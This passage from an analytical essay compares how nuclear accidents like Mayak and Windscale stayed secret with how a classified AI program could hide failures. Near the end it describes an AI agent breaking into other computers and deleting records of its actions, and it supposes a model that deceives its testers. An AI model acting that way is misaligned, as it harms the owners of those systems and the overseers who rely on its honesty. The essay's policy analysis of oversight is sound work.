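Military haste explains the accidents better than it explains the secrecy. It led Moscow to push Mayak too hard. In Britain, Macmillan withheld the Penney report on the Windscale fire to protect the chance of renewed nuclear cooperation with the United States. That cooperation resumed in 1958, but the report stayed closed for almost 30 more years. Macmillan's reason no longer applied, but no official gained anything by releasing it.

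State ownership also seems to have mattered less than secrecy. Private companies ran Hanford, Rocky Flats and Fernald, and the public learned no more about them than about state-run Windscale. If anything, using contractors helped expose the facts, because neighbors could sue the company at Fernald and prosecutors could charge the one at Rocky Flats.

Secrecy laws let officials legally hide accidents for reasons any organization might have, such as fear of embarrassment, cost or losing a partner. The laws also blocked the usual ways corporate secrets get out. Lawyers found the asbestos letters by demanding the companies' files, and a judge would probably have denied that demand if the files had been classified.

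Like the nuclear programs, a classified AI program would be secret, and it would probably be rushed too, since American officials describe AI as a race with China. It might not be state-owned, but ownership would make little difference to how well it could hide an accident.

These cases may not be typical. Like the list of press exposures, the table leaves out accidents that are still secret, so it probably understates the average delay. On the other hand, historians write about disasters, and a plant that reported a small fault and fixed it would rarely appear in their books. Most of the nuclear accidents also predate the American records law of 1966 and the environmental laws of the 1970s. The faster exposure of illegal waste handling at Rocky Flats suggests that these laws helped.

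### Radiation and runaway software

Radiation is hard to hide because anyone with the right instrument can detect it, but instruments can reveal an accident without forcing anyone to explain or correct it. On April 28, 1986, workers at a Swedish power station found radioactive particles on their shoes, and that evening the Soviet government admitted that something had happened at Chernobyl. In the fall of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Weather models traced it to the southern Urals, where Mayak still operates, according to *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*. Russian authorities have repeatedly denied that Mayak was involved, and no country has taken responsibility.

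An AI agent that breaks into other people's computers also leaves evidence outside the site that runs it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. That evidence can be harder to trace than a radioactive isotope, which can indicate the kind of plant it came from, because an agent can work through rented servers and delete the records of what it did.

A model that deceived its testers would be easier to hide than a nuclear accident. Thousands of people worked at Mayak, and in 1960 a Soviet scientist driving through the region saw road signs telling motorists not to stop, and only chimneys left where villages had been. Only a few dozen people might know about the model, and its deception would leave no destroyed villages or contaminated soil as evidence.

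Foreign spies might learn of an accident, as the CIA did with Mayak. China could publicize an American accident to embarrass Washington. But it might say nothing, to protect its sources or because its own laboratories were taking the same risk.
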